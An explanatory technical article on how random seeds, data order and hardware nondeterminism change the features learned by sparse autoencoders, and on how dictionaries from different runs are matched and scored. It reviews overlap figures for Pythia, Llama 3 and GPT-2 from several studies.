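# Seed dependence of sparse autoencoder features and the limits of releasing one trained dictionary

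## What a sparse autoencoder is and where chance enters its training

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can interpret. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms people can understand. Training produces a dictionary, which is a long list of directions that each ideally stand for one recognisable property of the text, such as Arabic script or a legal citation. Because large dictionaries are expensive to train, some laboratories publish theirs. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind released more than 400 SAEs, with over 30 million directions in total, in *Gemma Scope* (2024).

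Training starts from random numbers, and two runs that differ only in those numbers produce dictionaries that only partly overlap. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two large SAEs for the language model Llama 3 8B shared just 30% of their features. A published dictionary is therefore one of many that the same recipe could have produced, which makes findings that rest on it harder to check.

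### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each layer of the model computes numbers called activations for every token. At a given place in the network, a token's activations form a vector $x$ with $n$ entries. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a transformer (the standard design for language models) with a single layer of 512 neurons, so $x$ had 512 entries, one per neuron.

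Such a vector is hard to read neuron by neuron, because a neuron often does not match one clean feature of the input. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) remark in *Toy Models of Superposition* that it would be very convenient if each neuron did. One neuron in the 512-neuron model fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and a common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons, or direction in the $n$-dimensional space. This can work because features are sparse, meaning that few are present on any one token, so they seldom interfere. If this explanation is right, the right unit of analysis is a direction, but nobody knows the directions beforehand, or how many there are.

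### How an SAE rebuilds an activation

An SAE searches for these directions by learning to take activations apart and put them back together. It has two halves, an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The encoder turns the activation $x$ into $M$ numbers, most of them zero, and the decoder turns those numbers into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The dictionary size $M$ is much larger than $n$: in *Gemma Scope* it runs from about 16,000 to about a million. Written out, the reconstruction is a weighted sum,

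$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W_{dec}$. One row of the encoder together with its column of the decoder makes up a latent. The row determines when the latent is active and how strongly, and the column is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. "Feature" here means the property of the input that a latent seems to stand for, although many papers use the word for both.

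Bricken and colleagues describe in detail a latent that responds mostly to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The latent is not active on some instances of the Arabic prefix "al-", where another latent specific to Arabic script is active instead.

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss with two parts:

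$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second term, the sparsity penalty, grows as more latents become active, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without some pressure toward sparsity, an SAE with more latents than input dimensions could copy $x$ perfectly using meaningless directions. L0, the average number of latents active on a token, is the usual measure of sparsity.

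Three architectures differ mainly in the function $\sigma$ and the penalty $S$. A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero and penalises the sum of the latent activations (the L1 penalty). Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Jumping Ahead* that this penalty depends on the size of activations as well as their number, so it shrinks them and harms reconstruction. Scaling the encoder down and the decoder up would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so researchers usually fix the length of every decoder vector at one.

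In a TopK SAE, the design that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, scaled to 16 million latents, only the $k$ largest values survive on each token. The loss then needs no sparsity penalty, because $k$ fixes L0 directly. A JumpReLU SAE instead gives every latent its own threshold $\theta_i$ and zeroes whatever falls below it:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_{\theta}(z) = z \, H(z - \theta)$$

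Here $H$ is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. The penalty is the number of active latents. This number changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore estimate a gradient from the values that fall in a narrow window around each threshold.

Suppose five latents have the values 3.1, 2.0, 0.9, 0.2 and −1.4 before applying $\sigma$. ReLU keeps the first four. TopK with $k = 2$ keeps 3.1 and 2.0. JumpReLU with all thresholds at 0.5 keeps the first three, and on another token it might keep none or all five.

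### One training run, step by step

A dictionary depends partly on what a team chooses before training: the architecture, the dictionary size, the target sparsity, the amount of text, the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) and the batch size (how many activations go into each update). These choices vary a good deal. For example, Lieberum and colleagues used batches of 4,096 activations, while Gao and colleagues used 131,072 in most experiments. Teams often choose their settings through sweeps, which are sets of runs that vary one or more settings. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call the choice of dictionary size subjective and advise trying several sizes for the task at hand.

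Chance enters through the choice of text. Researchers run the language model over a sample of text and store its activations in an activation cache. Bricken and colleagues sampled 250 tokens from each of 40 million passages in the Pile, a public text collection. This gave them 10 billion vectors, and they trained on just over 8 billion of them. A different draw of passages or tokens would have contained different rare features.

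Lieberum and colleagues set an SAE's starting weights by filling the decoder with random numbers, scaling each column to length one and copying the transposed matrix into the encoder. They set every bias to zero and every threshold to 0.001. Only the directions of the decoder vectors are therefore random, and they are determined by the seed, the number that fixes a program's random draws. When Paulo and Belrose compared seeds, they gave every SAE the same data in the same order, so that only the starting weights differed. They also learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in *Gemma Scope* started from the same seed. Agreement between two of these SAEs is therefore weak evidence that they would still agree if they had started from different seeds.

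**The order of the activations.** Each update starts from the weights the previous one produced, so training depends on the order of the batches as well as their content. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled activations in buckets of about a million. They suspected that a perfect shuffle would not help much, but did not test this systematically. Many of their training jobs also shared data servers. Because of crashes, interruptions and differences in dictionary size, the jobs ran at different speeds, so they did not all see the same data or the same order. Repeating a run under this arrangement would require a record of the batches it received as well as the seed for the starting weights.

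Some latents die during training, meaning that they stop firing and contribute nothing from then on. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die when they took no countermeasures. Bricken and colleagues revived dead latents by giving them new directions through a second random draw, partway through training. At four set points, they identified the latents that had not fired for 12,500 steps and computed the loss on a random subset of 819,200 inputs. For each dead latent, they drew one input with probability proportional to the square of its loss, scaled it to length one, and used it as the latent's new decoder vector. They gave the new encoder row the same direction but made it short, so that the latent would fire only weakly at first.

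Gao and colleagues revive dead latents without a new random draw. Their auxiliary loss trains dead latents to reconstruct the error that the live ones leave. Together with an encoder initialized as a copy of the decoder, it left only 7% of latents dead in their largest SAE. The method remains in use, for example in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026). Which latents recover, and in which direction, still depends on their weights at that point, and so on the initialization.

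Hardware is one source of chance in training. Computers round after every addition, so $(a+b)+c$ and $a+(b+c)$ can differ in their last digits. The graphics processors (GPUs) that train neural networks split long sums among thousands of threads, and the split depends on the chip and the software routine. One device typically repeats its own results, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), but nothing guarantees that results from two GPU designs will match. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists further causes in the software, such as automatic selection among algorithms and atomic operations, in which threads add to a common total in no fixed order. PyTorch, a widely used training library, has deterministic options that avoid some of this variation. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and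 deep learning applications* (2024) examines them.

Differences in the last digit can grow during training. *Reproducible by Seed?* cites work by Summers and Dinneen, who changed a single bit in a network's starting weights and got a vastly different final model. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that models trained on different GPU types can reach similar accuracy and still make very different predictions. These results come from deep learning in general, and rounding may affect an SAE less because it has only one hidden layer.

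### Why latent numbers carry no meaning

Two finished SAEs do not allow a direct, number-by-number comparison, and the reason has nothing to do with how well they agree. The reconstruction is a sum, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Let $P$ be a permutation matrix, one that only reorders. Replace $W_{enc}$ with $P W_{enc}$, $b_{enc}$ with $P b_{enc}$ and $W_{dec}$ with $W_{dec} P^{\top}$. The latent activations come out as $P f$ in place of $f$, and since $P^{\top}P$ is the identity,

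$$W_{dec} P^{\top} P f = W_{dec} f.$$

Reordering an SAE's latents, along with their weights, does not change its output for any input. This holds for all three architectures because ReLU acts on each latent separately, TopK selects latents only by size, and JumpReLU thresholds can be reordered with their latents.

Paulo and Belrose describe a "shuffled" SAE, in which the latents are reordered. It computes the same function and contains the same features as the original, though its weights may look very different. For an SAE with 32,768 latents, the number of equivalent orderings has more than 130,000 digits. Latent 3,450 in one run therefore has no particular connection to latent 3,450 in a run from another seed, and any comparison has to begin by matching the latents. ReLU networks have a second symmetry, in which a latent's encoder is scaled up and its decoder vector is scaled down by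 the same factor, but fixing the decoder vectors at length one removes it.

### The hope for a canonical set of features

Much of the early ambition for SAEs rested on the assumption that two good dictionaries of the same activations would contain the same features, though perhaps in a different order. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Paulo and Belrose explain that researchers hoped to use a list of every feature in a model to verify safety claims, such as that the model will never lie. Such a claim covers everything the model might compute, so a list with gaps cannot support it, and if the list changes with the seed, it is unclear which list to check.

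Leask and colleagues tested completeness by inserting latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some of these latents improved the reconstruction, which means that the smaller SAE had missed information. To test atomicity, they trained SAEs on the decoder vectors of other SAEs, and a latent for "Einstein" split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The sparsity penalty encourages such combined latents because they reduce the number that must be active at once. For example, six latents can describe three colours and three shapes with two active at a time, but a large dictionary has room for nine latents, one for each combination, and then only one needs to be active.

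Neither result settles whether an SAE's dictionary is unique, which is tested by changing the seed, since an SAE could in principle miss the same features and bundle the same others on every run. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, treat agreement between runs as a precondition for canonical features and require every vector $a_i$ in one dictionary to equal some vector in the other, up to order and a non-zero scaling factor. They argue that suitable architectures and training can bring SAEs close to this standard. Paulo and Belrose instead conclude from their overlap figures that an SAE is a pragmatically useful way to divide up activation space. Part of the dispute is about what divergence between runs means, because Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that latents which don't recur individually can still lie in regions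 that do.

In an early update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, their online journal, Anthropic's researchers cautioned that they kept finding interpretable features but lacked clear evidence that these were the true ones, or all of them. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) advises researchers to present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition. That seems the safer default, since a good reconstruction by itself does not rule out other dictionaries that do equally well.

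### What it means to replicate a finding

"Replication" can mean several things when a finding rests on an SAE. If the finding is that a particular latent tracks Arabic script, the simplest check is to rerun the analysis on the released dictionary by passing fresh text through the language model and counting the tokens on which the latent fires. Because the weights are fixed, this check involves none of the chance in training. It can reveal a mistake in the original analysis, but it can't distinguish a quirk of one training run from a stable property of the model.

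Another team could instead retrain the dictionary by the same recipe. Using the same seed, data order and hardware tests whether the published description produces the published dictionary. Changing the seed shows how much of the dictionary depends on it. Releases rarely make it easy to compare seeds, though *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) includes SAEs trained with extra seeds at four selected layers of each model, for only one combination of dictionary size and L0.

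The most demanding check is to reach the same conclusion with an independently trained dictionary, even if its individual latents differ. Bricken and colleagues did this for Arabic script, and they changed the language model too. They trained a second transformer from a different seed, trained a dictionary on its activations for different tokens, and looked for the latent whose activity best matched that of the original latent. It also responded to Arabic script, and its activity had a correlation of 0.91 with the original's over about 41 million tokens. They had picked Arabic script partly because it is easy to define, and they describe their examples as cherry-picked, so the result does not show how closely a typical latent would be matched.

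These checks can give different results for the same dictionary. When a team retrains with a new seed, most latents may change while the one for Arabic script returns. The claim about Arabic script then still holds, even though the dictionary as a whole was not reproduced. A claim that a feature is absent is less secure. Paulo and Belrose found interpretable latents in one run that had no counterpart in another, so a search of a single dictionary can miss a feature that another seed would have produced.

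## How features from two dictionaries are matched and scored

To decide whether a latent has a counterpart in another dictionary, researchers need a measure of how alike two latents are and a rule for pairing them. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, and for decoder vectors of length one it equals their dot product. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each give a table of about a billion cosines, one for every pair. Most studies count a pair as a match if its cosine is above 0.7. They differ in how they select pairs from the table and how they calculate a single score from those pairs.

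### Nearest neighbours and one-to-one matching

The simplest rule takes each latent $a_i$ in dictionary A and looks up the most similar latent in dictionary B:

$$m_i = \max_j \, \cos(a_i, b_j)$$

The average of $m_i$ over all of A is the mean maximum cosine similarity. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, trace it to the first public report on SAEs as an interpretability tool, which Sharkey and colleagues published in 2022. Matching each latent in A to its nearest neighbour in B takes little compute and works for dictionaries of different sizes. The matching is many-to-one, since several latents in A can have the same nearest neighbour in B.

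One-to-one matching gives every latent in A its own partner in B. Of all possible pairings, it uses the one with the largest total similarity:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \cos(a_i, b_{\pi(i)})$$

Here $\pi$ is a permutation, and $\pi(i)$ is the index of the B latent paired with $a_i$. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for problems such as assigning workers to jobs, finds the best permutation without trying them all. Its running time grows with the cube of the dictionary size, so four times as many latents take about 64 times as long. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026; the conference version of their position paper) reports that comparing two dictionaries with 65,536 latents took a few hours on a multi-core processor.

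A case with two latents on each side shows how the rules can disagree:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.20 |

Under maximum cosine similarity, A1 and A2 both have B1 as their nearest neighbour, at 0.90 and 0.85, so both exceed the 0.7 threshold and count as shared. Under one-to-one matching, pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 gives a total similarity of 1.10, while pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 1.15. The Hungarian algorithm chooses the second pairing because its total is higher, even though this separates A1 from B1, the closest pair in the table. A2 then counts as shared, at 0.85, but A1 does not, at 0.30. The average similarity is 0.875 under the first rule and 0.575 under the second.

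Maximum cosine similarity also depends on which dictionary the comparison starts from. When it starts from B, both latents have A1 as their nearest neighbour, with similarities of 0.90 for B1 and 0.30 for B2, so only B1 counts as shared. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) average over both directions to address this in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*.

On real SAEs the choice of rule makes little difference. When Gerasimov and colleagues applied both rules to the same dictionaries, 97.8% of the latents matched under at least one rule were matched under both. Paulo and Belrose also found that the share of shared features hardly changed. In the few cases where a latent's nearest neighbour was closer than its assigned partner, that neighbour already belonged to another pair, as B1 does in the example. This happens when two latents in one dictionary have the same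 nearest neighbour in the other, which is most likely when the two are near-duplicates. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found few near-duplicates at any of the three sparsity levels they tested.

### Comparing when latents fire

An SAE's encoder and decoder can drift apart during training, so a close match between two decoder vectors does not guarantee that the latents fire on the same tokens. Paulo and Belrose therefore compute two one-to-one matchings, one from the decoders $D_1$ and $D_2$ and one from the encoders $E_1$ and $E_2$:

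$$P_{dec} = \arg\max_{P}\, \mathrm{tr}(P^{\top} D_1^{\top} D_2), \qquad P_{enc} = \arg\max_{P}\, \mathrm{tr}(P^{\top} E_1 E_2^{\top})$$

Every decoder column and encoder row is first scaled to length one, so the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) is the total cosine similarity of the matched pairs. A feature counts as shared only if the encoder and decoder matchings pair the same two latents and both cosines exceed 0.7. The 30% overlap for Llama 3 8B was calculated with this strict rule. In the main comparison, of two SAEs for the small language model Pythia-160M, similarity averaged 0.72 where the matchings agreed and 0.33 where they disagreed, so most of the disagreement involved latents that had no good match.

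The encoder requirement can affect the measured overlap far more than the choice between nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching. Jedryszek and Crook trained SAEs on MNIST images of handwritten digits. In one setting, 48.3% of latents had a decoder match above 0.7 in a run from another seed, but only 1.7% met the strict rule. For their TopK SAEs on a language model, the shares were below 10% and below 2%. Overlap figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless they treat the encoder the same way.

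*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) applies a many-to-one version of the strict rule to transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input. A latent in run A counts as shared if at least one latent in run B has both encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 with it. The paper reports the result as a share of the dictionary and as a share of all activations, since some latents fire much more often than others.

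A more direct way to compare when latents fire is to run both SAEs on the same inputs. Lim and colleagues matched latents by decoder cosine and then correlated their activations on 1.3 million tokens of text. For latents with a match in every other run, the median correlation with the best match was 0.90 at two of the three sparsity levels. The median correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03. This is good evidence that a high decoder cosine usually identifies the right latent rather than a neighbour of it.

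*Beyond SAEs* (2026) matched latents from SAEs trained on the image model CLIP, once by decoder cosine and once by each latent's pattern of activation over 50,000 images. For the ReLU SAEs, the average decoder similarity was 0.525 with the first method and 0.496 with the second. The architectures ranked in the same order under both methods.

### One score for a whole dictionary

Song and colleagues propose the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC) as a standard score. It is the average absolute cosine similarity under the best one-to-one matching:

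$$\text{PW-MCC}(A, B) = \frac{1}{M} \max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{|a_i \cdot b_{\pi(i)}|}{\lVert a_i \rVert_2 \, \lVert b_{\pi(i)} \rVert_2}$$

For the two-by-two example, the score is 0.575. With more than two runs, Song and colleagues average the score over all pairs of runs. In their experience, two or three runs give a stable estimate.

PW-MCC takes the absolute value of the cosine because its definition of equivalent dictionaries allows negative scaling factors. This convention comes from independent component analysis, an older method for separating mixed signals, in which the sign of a component is arbitrary. It fits SAEs less well because latent activations in the standard designs cannot be negative. A latent with a reversed decoder vector therefore pushes the reconstruction the opposite way, yet PW-MCC scores the pair as a perfect match. Paulo and Belrose avoid this problem by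 using the signed cosine, as do Gerasimov and colleagues.

Song and colleagues tested whether SAEs that agree across runs have also found the true features, using artificial data generated from a known dictionary of 16 vectors in 8 dimensions. They trained five SAEs of each of two types and compared them with each other and with the true dictionary. The SAEs' agreement with each other and their agreement with the true dictionary rose and fell together during training and ended at similar values. These SAEs had exactly as many latents as there were true features. Nobody knows the right number for a language model, so a high PW-MCC there is weaker evidence that the SAE has found the true features.

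An average such as PW-MCC and a share above a threshold can rank the same SAEs in opposite orders. Jedryszek and Crook's results include a clear case, from MNIST SAEs trained with an extra penalty on the squared size of the weights:

| Starting weights | Mean maximum cosine | Share above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder drawn separately | 0.506 | 7.4% |
| Decoder copied from encoder | 0.386 | 42.9% |

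The SAEs with separate starting weights have a higher average matched cosine but a much lower share of latents matched above 0.7. Even if all of their matches above 0.7 were perfect, the remaining latents would have to average about 0.47, so most latents have a partial match. In the SAEs with copied starting weights, the latents below the threshold can average at most about 0.15, so those dictionaries are split between latents with a close match and latents with practically none. The share is the better measure of how many individual latents will return. The average is better for measuring how closely the dictionaries resemble each other overall, but it includes partial matches too weak to count as the same feature. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, shows how the matches are distributed by reporting the mean and median matched cosine along with the shares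 above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

Dead latents affect both kinds of score because they count toward the size of the dictionary but rarely have a match. In Lim and colleagues' least sparse SAEs, 21% of latents fired often enough to count as live. Stable latents made up 3.4% of all latents but about 16% of live ones. According to Brzozowski and Chung, different rates of dead latents may help explain why Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less consistent than ReLU SAEs while Song and colleagues found the reverse.

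### Reappearance over many runs

A comparison of two runs gives each latent a yes or a no, which may be luck. Gerasimov and colleagues instead estimate how likely each latent is to return. They train $N + 1$ SAEs that differ only in their seeds, take one as the anchor, and count the other runs that contain a match for each of its latents:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left\{ \max_j \cos\left(a_i, b_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7 \right\}$$

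The term in the sum is 1 if run $k$ contains a match and 0 if not. This applies the many-to-one rule to decoder vectors, which takes far less computation than running the Hungarian algorithm for every pair of runs. In their main experiment, they trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 activations, so each SAE was compared with $N = 95$ others. They call a latent stable if its reappearance probability is at least 0.95, which requires a match in at least 91 of those 95 runs, and unstable if the probability is at most 0.05, which allows no more than four matches.

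The average of $\hat{p}_i$ over all latents is the share of the anchor dictionary's latents that, on average, have a match in another run. It was about 0.75 in this experiment. The average would be the same if every latent had a three-in-four chance of recurring, or if three quarters always recurred and the rest never did. A single pair of runs cannot distinguish these cases. The results from the 96 runs were closer to the second case. Many latents recurred almost every time, a smaller group almost never did, and relatively few were in between.

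Studies with fewer seeds often use the same terms for a weaker standard. Lim and colleagues trained three seeds in their main experiments and labelled a latent stable if it had a match in both other runs. A latent with a true reappearance probability of 0.7 would pass that test 49% of the time, but it would have practically no chance of matching in 91 runs out of 95. Some latents that are stable by the three-seed definition would therefore fall in the middle group if the researchers had trained 96 seeds.

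### What moving the threshold does

A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. At that angle, one vector accounts for only about half of the other's squared length. Two latents that each have a cosine of 0.7 with a third can be perpendicular to each other, so if latent A matches B and B matches C, A may not match C.

Raising the threshold makes matches rarer. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised it for several architectures, the stable share of features fell and the unstable share rose in all of them. ReLU SAEs remained the most stable, followed by JumpReLU SAEs and then TopK SAEs. Comparisons between architectures at a single threshold are therefore fairly safe, but the percentages depend on the threshold chosen.

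The threshold's effect on which features count as matched depends on how the similarities are distributed. Paulo and Belrose found two clusters, one of close matches and one of nearly unrelated pairs. Moving the threshold changes few results while it stays in the gap between the clusters, but many once it enters one.

Comparing descriptions of matched latents gives some idea of what a given cosine means. Song and colleagues had a language model describe the latents in matched pairs and rate the similarity of the two descriptions from 1 to 10. The ratings averaged 8.3 for pairs with a cosine above 0.58, 4.1 for pairs between 0.34 and 0.58, and 1.7 for pairs below about 0.11. But in one pair from the middle band, both latents responded to the word "yellow". At a threshold of 0.7, this pair would count as a failure to recur, although a person reading the descriptions would probably say the two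 latents were the same feature.

### What chance alone would produce

The similarity of two random directions in $d$ dimensions varies around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. Maximum cosine similarity, however, takes the best of many candidates, and with $n$ of them the best is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{d}}.$$

Two unrelated dictionaries with $n = 32{,}768$ latents and $d = 768$ dimensions would have a mean maximum cosine of about 0.16, so a score of 0.32 would be only twice this baseline. The baseline rises with the number of latents and falls with the number of dimensions, so the same score can mean different things for different models.

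Counts above 0.7 hardly need this correction. In 768 dimensions, the probability that two random directions have a cosine above 0.7 is less than one in $10^{100}$. Directions in real dictionaries are not evenly spread, though, so Lim and colleagues rotated one of the two dictionaries at random, which preserves the angles within it but destroys any correspondence with the other. After the rotation, no pair had a cosine of 0.7 or more.

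A baseline of random directions can still be too low if the decoder vectors all share a common component. Language model activations often have a large mean, and vectors that include it will look similar whatever else they represent. Brzozowski and Chung grouped activations from Pythia-160M into clusters and found an average cosine similarity of 0.362 between the cluster centres. After they subtracted the mean activation, the average similarity was 0.002. The problem mainly affects SAEs whose decoder vectors are built from averages of the data.

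To check whether SAE training produces stable latents from any input, Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, leaving most of them unstable over a wide range of thresholds. Automatic descriptions of these latents could still score well, so description scores alone would not have revealed the instability.

Two pieces of work presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) make random baselines a routine part of scoring. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* derives the expected mean maximum cosine of random dictionaries from the statistics of the largest of many dot products. The predictions came within 0.03% of simulated values for 128 to 1,024 dimensions. Liu then used them to interpret scores for TopK SAEs trained on the 128-dimensional activations of a small transformer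 that had learned arithmetic modulo 113. The SAEs stopped improving at reconstruction by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when their agreement across seeds still looked random. Agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times the baseline. This implies a baseline of about 0.30, well above the 0.16 of the earlier example. On the larger model Pythia-410M, dictionaries of very different sizes all reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the baseline after enough training.

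*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, also titled *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, reports each score against its own random baseline. Separate baselines are needed because one-to-one matching can use each feature only once, which makes its chance level lower than that of maximum cosine similarity. In runs with little compute, decoder similarity was within 1.5% of the baseline even though reconstruction seemed to have converged. Longer training raised decoder similarity, but agreement in the latents' activations lagged behind. The study also treats scores from different pairs of seeds as dependent, because with three seeds, each run appears in two of the three pairs.

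A score well above the random baseline can still be misleading. When Liu revived dead latents during training, agreement across seeds jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below the level of SAEs trained without this step. Liu attributes the jump to the training procedure, not to anything the SAEs had learned. One possible explanation comes from the revival method that Bricken and colleagues used, which points dead latents toward inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. If two runs fail on the same inputs, their revived latents will briefly point in the same directions. Stopping at epoch 10 would have given a higher agreement score than the 0.73 that ordinary training reached after more than 1,000 epochs.

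## How many features recur when only the seed changes

In the two main studies, between 30% and 75% of a TopK SAE's features had a match in another run that differed only in its seed. Earlier work on ReLU SAEs found matches for more than 90%. The studies used different models, SAE designs and rules for what counts as a match, which can account for much of the spread in these figures.

### Two seeds on Pythia-160M

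The lower figures come from Paulo and Belrose, who posted their results in January 2025 and published them at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026. They used activations from the output of the sixth multilayer perceptron (MLP) in Pythia-160M. An MLP is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. The layer adds the MLP's output to the residual stream, the running vector that carries a token's information from one layer to the next.

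Each SAE had 32,768 latents and trained on the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, Pythia's training data. Each update used 32 passages of 2,049 tokens, for a total of about 122,000 updates. The SAEs differed only in their starting weights.

Two of these SAEs shared 42% of their features under the strict rule, which compares encoders as well as decoders. In one shared pair, with a similarity of 0.97, both latents respond to adverbs of frequency such as "often". In another, with a similarity of 0.75, both respond to percent signs. In the 2025 version of the paper, Paulo and Belrose suggest that close to 60% of learned features may depend on the seed. That interpretation is probably too strong, because it treats every unmatched latent as a feature the other SAE lacks. The other SAE may spread the same information over several latents or have a similar latent that just misses the threshold.

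Overlap was 30% for Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for Pythia-160M. Several differences could explain the drop. Llama 3 8B has about 50 times as many parameters, and its SAEs were larger, with 131,072 latents, and trained on a different text collection, RedPajama. Within Pythia, overlap was nearly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one, so the sixth MLP did not have unusually low overlap.

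### The earlier figure of 53%

Before the paper appeared, EleutherAI, both authors' research group, published a blog post reporting 53% for what looks like the same experiment. The model, MLP, dictionary size, amount of text and 0.7 threshold are all the same, as are the average similarities reported for the matched latents. This suggests that the post and the paper describe the same two SAEs but count differently, though neither explains the discrepancy.

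Both written definitions require the two cosines to exceed 0.7, and they differ only in that the paper's also requires the two matchings to agree. This difference can't explain a gap of eleven percentage points, because according to the post, the threshold already excludes over 99% of the latents whose matchings disagree.

A looser test may explain some of the extra pairs in the 53%. One plot in the post applies the 0.7 threshold to the average of a pair's encoder and decoder cosines. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.80 and an encoder cosine of 0.65 would pass this test, with an average of 0.725, but fail the strict rule. It is a guess that the 53% was counted this way, but 42% is the better figure to cite regardless, since it comes from the later, published paper, which gives a full definition.

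### Nine seeds

A latent with no match in a second run might still have one in a third. Paulo and Belrose therefore trained seven more SAEs, for a total of nine, and matched latents between all 36 pairs. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight.

This is far more than a uniform chance of recurring would produce. If every latent had a 42% chance of a match in each run, independently of the others, only about 1% would go unmatched in eight runs:

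$$(1 - 0.42)^8 \approx 0.013$$

The same latents must therefore match repeatedly across runs. If 42% is typical of all the pairs, the 65% of latents that recur at all have a match in about two thirds of the other runs on average, since $0.42 / 0.65 \approx 0.65$.

The share of unmatched latents fell slowly as the number of seeds grew. Paulo and Belrose fitted the decline with a power law and found that adding a constant improved the fit significantly:

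$$u(k) \approx a\,k^{-b} + c$$

Here $u(k)$ is the share of latents found only in the base SAE when there are $k$ SAEs in total. A positive $c$ means that some latents would remain unmatched however many seeds a team trained. But the fit covers only two to nine SAEs, so it is weak evidence for what would happen with a hundred.

The blog post also reports a figure of 35%, but this is the share of features still unmatched with three SAEs, down from 47% with two. Its overlap between two SAEs was already higher, at 53%, so the two results can't be treated as points on the same curve.

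### Ninety-six seeds on GPT-2

Nine runs give only a coarse estimate of how often a particular latent recurs. In their June 2026 study, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, kept the 64 largest latent activations on each token and trained on 1 billion tokens of web text from the FineWeb dataset. Each update used 8,192 activations drawn at random from a buffer of about 262,000. These draws were the same in every run, so here too only the starting weights differed.

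The mean reappearance probability was about 0.75. Of the latents, 52% were stable, with a probability within 0.05 of 1, and 10% were unstable, with a probability within 0.05 of 0.

The other 38% must average a probability of roughly 0.6 for the overall mean to be 0.75. Many of them lie just below the stability cutoff. Among latents whose automatic descriptions scored well, 1,053 had a probability between 0.90 and 0.95, compared with 220 between 0.05 and 0.10.

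The proportions vary with the model and the layer. In a wider comparison at the same dictionary size, the most stable dictionary was at layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, with 68% of latents stable and 0.5% unstable. The least stable was at layer 4 of GPT-2, with 34% stable and 22% unstable. At layer 7 of GPT-2, 45% were stable and 8% unstable, which differs somewhat from the main experiment, so a gap of a few points between two settings may not mean much.

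### Why 42% and 75% do not conflict

The figure to compare with 42% is the mean reappearance probability of 0.75, because both measure the share of one dictionary's latents that have a match in another run. The stable share of 52% looks closer to 42%, but it counts only latents that recur almost every time. The two experiments differ in almost everything else:

| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
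|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia-160M | GPT-2 |
| Activations | Output of the sixth MLP | Residual stream at layer 7 |
| Latents per SAE | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Training text | 8 billion tokens of the Pile | 1 billion tokens of FineWeb |
| Matching | One-to-one, encoder and decoder | Nearest neighbour, decoder only |
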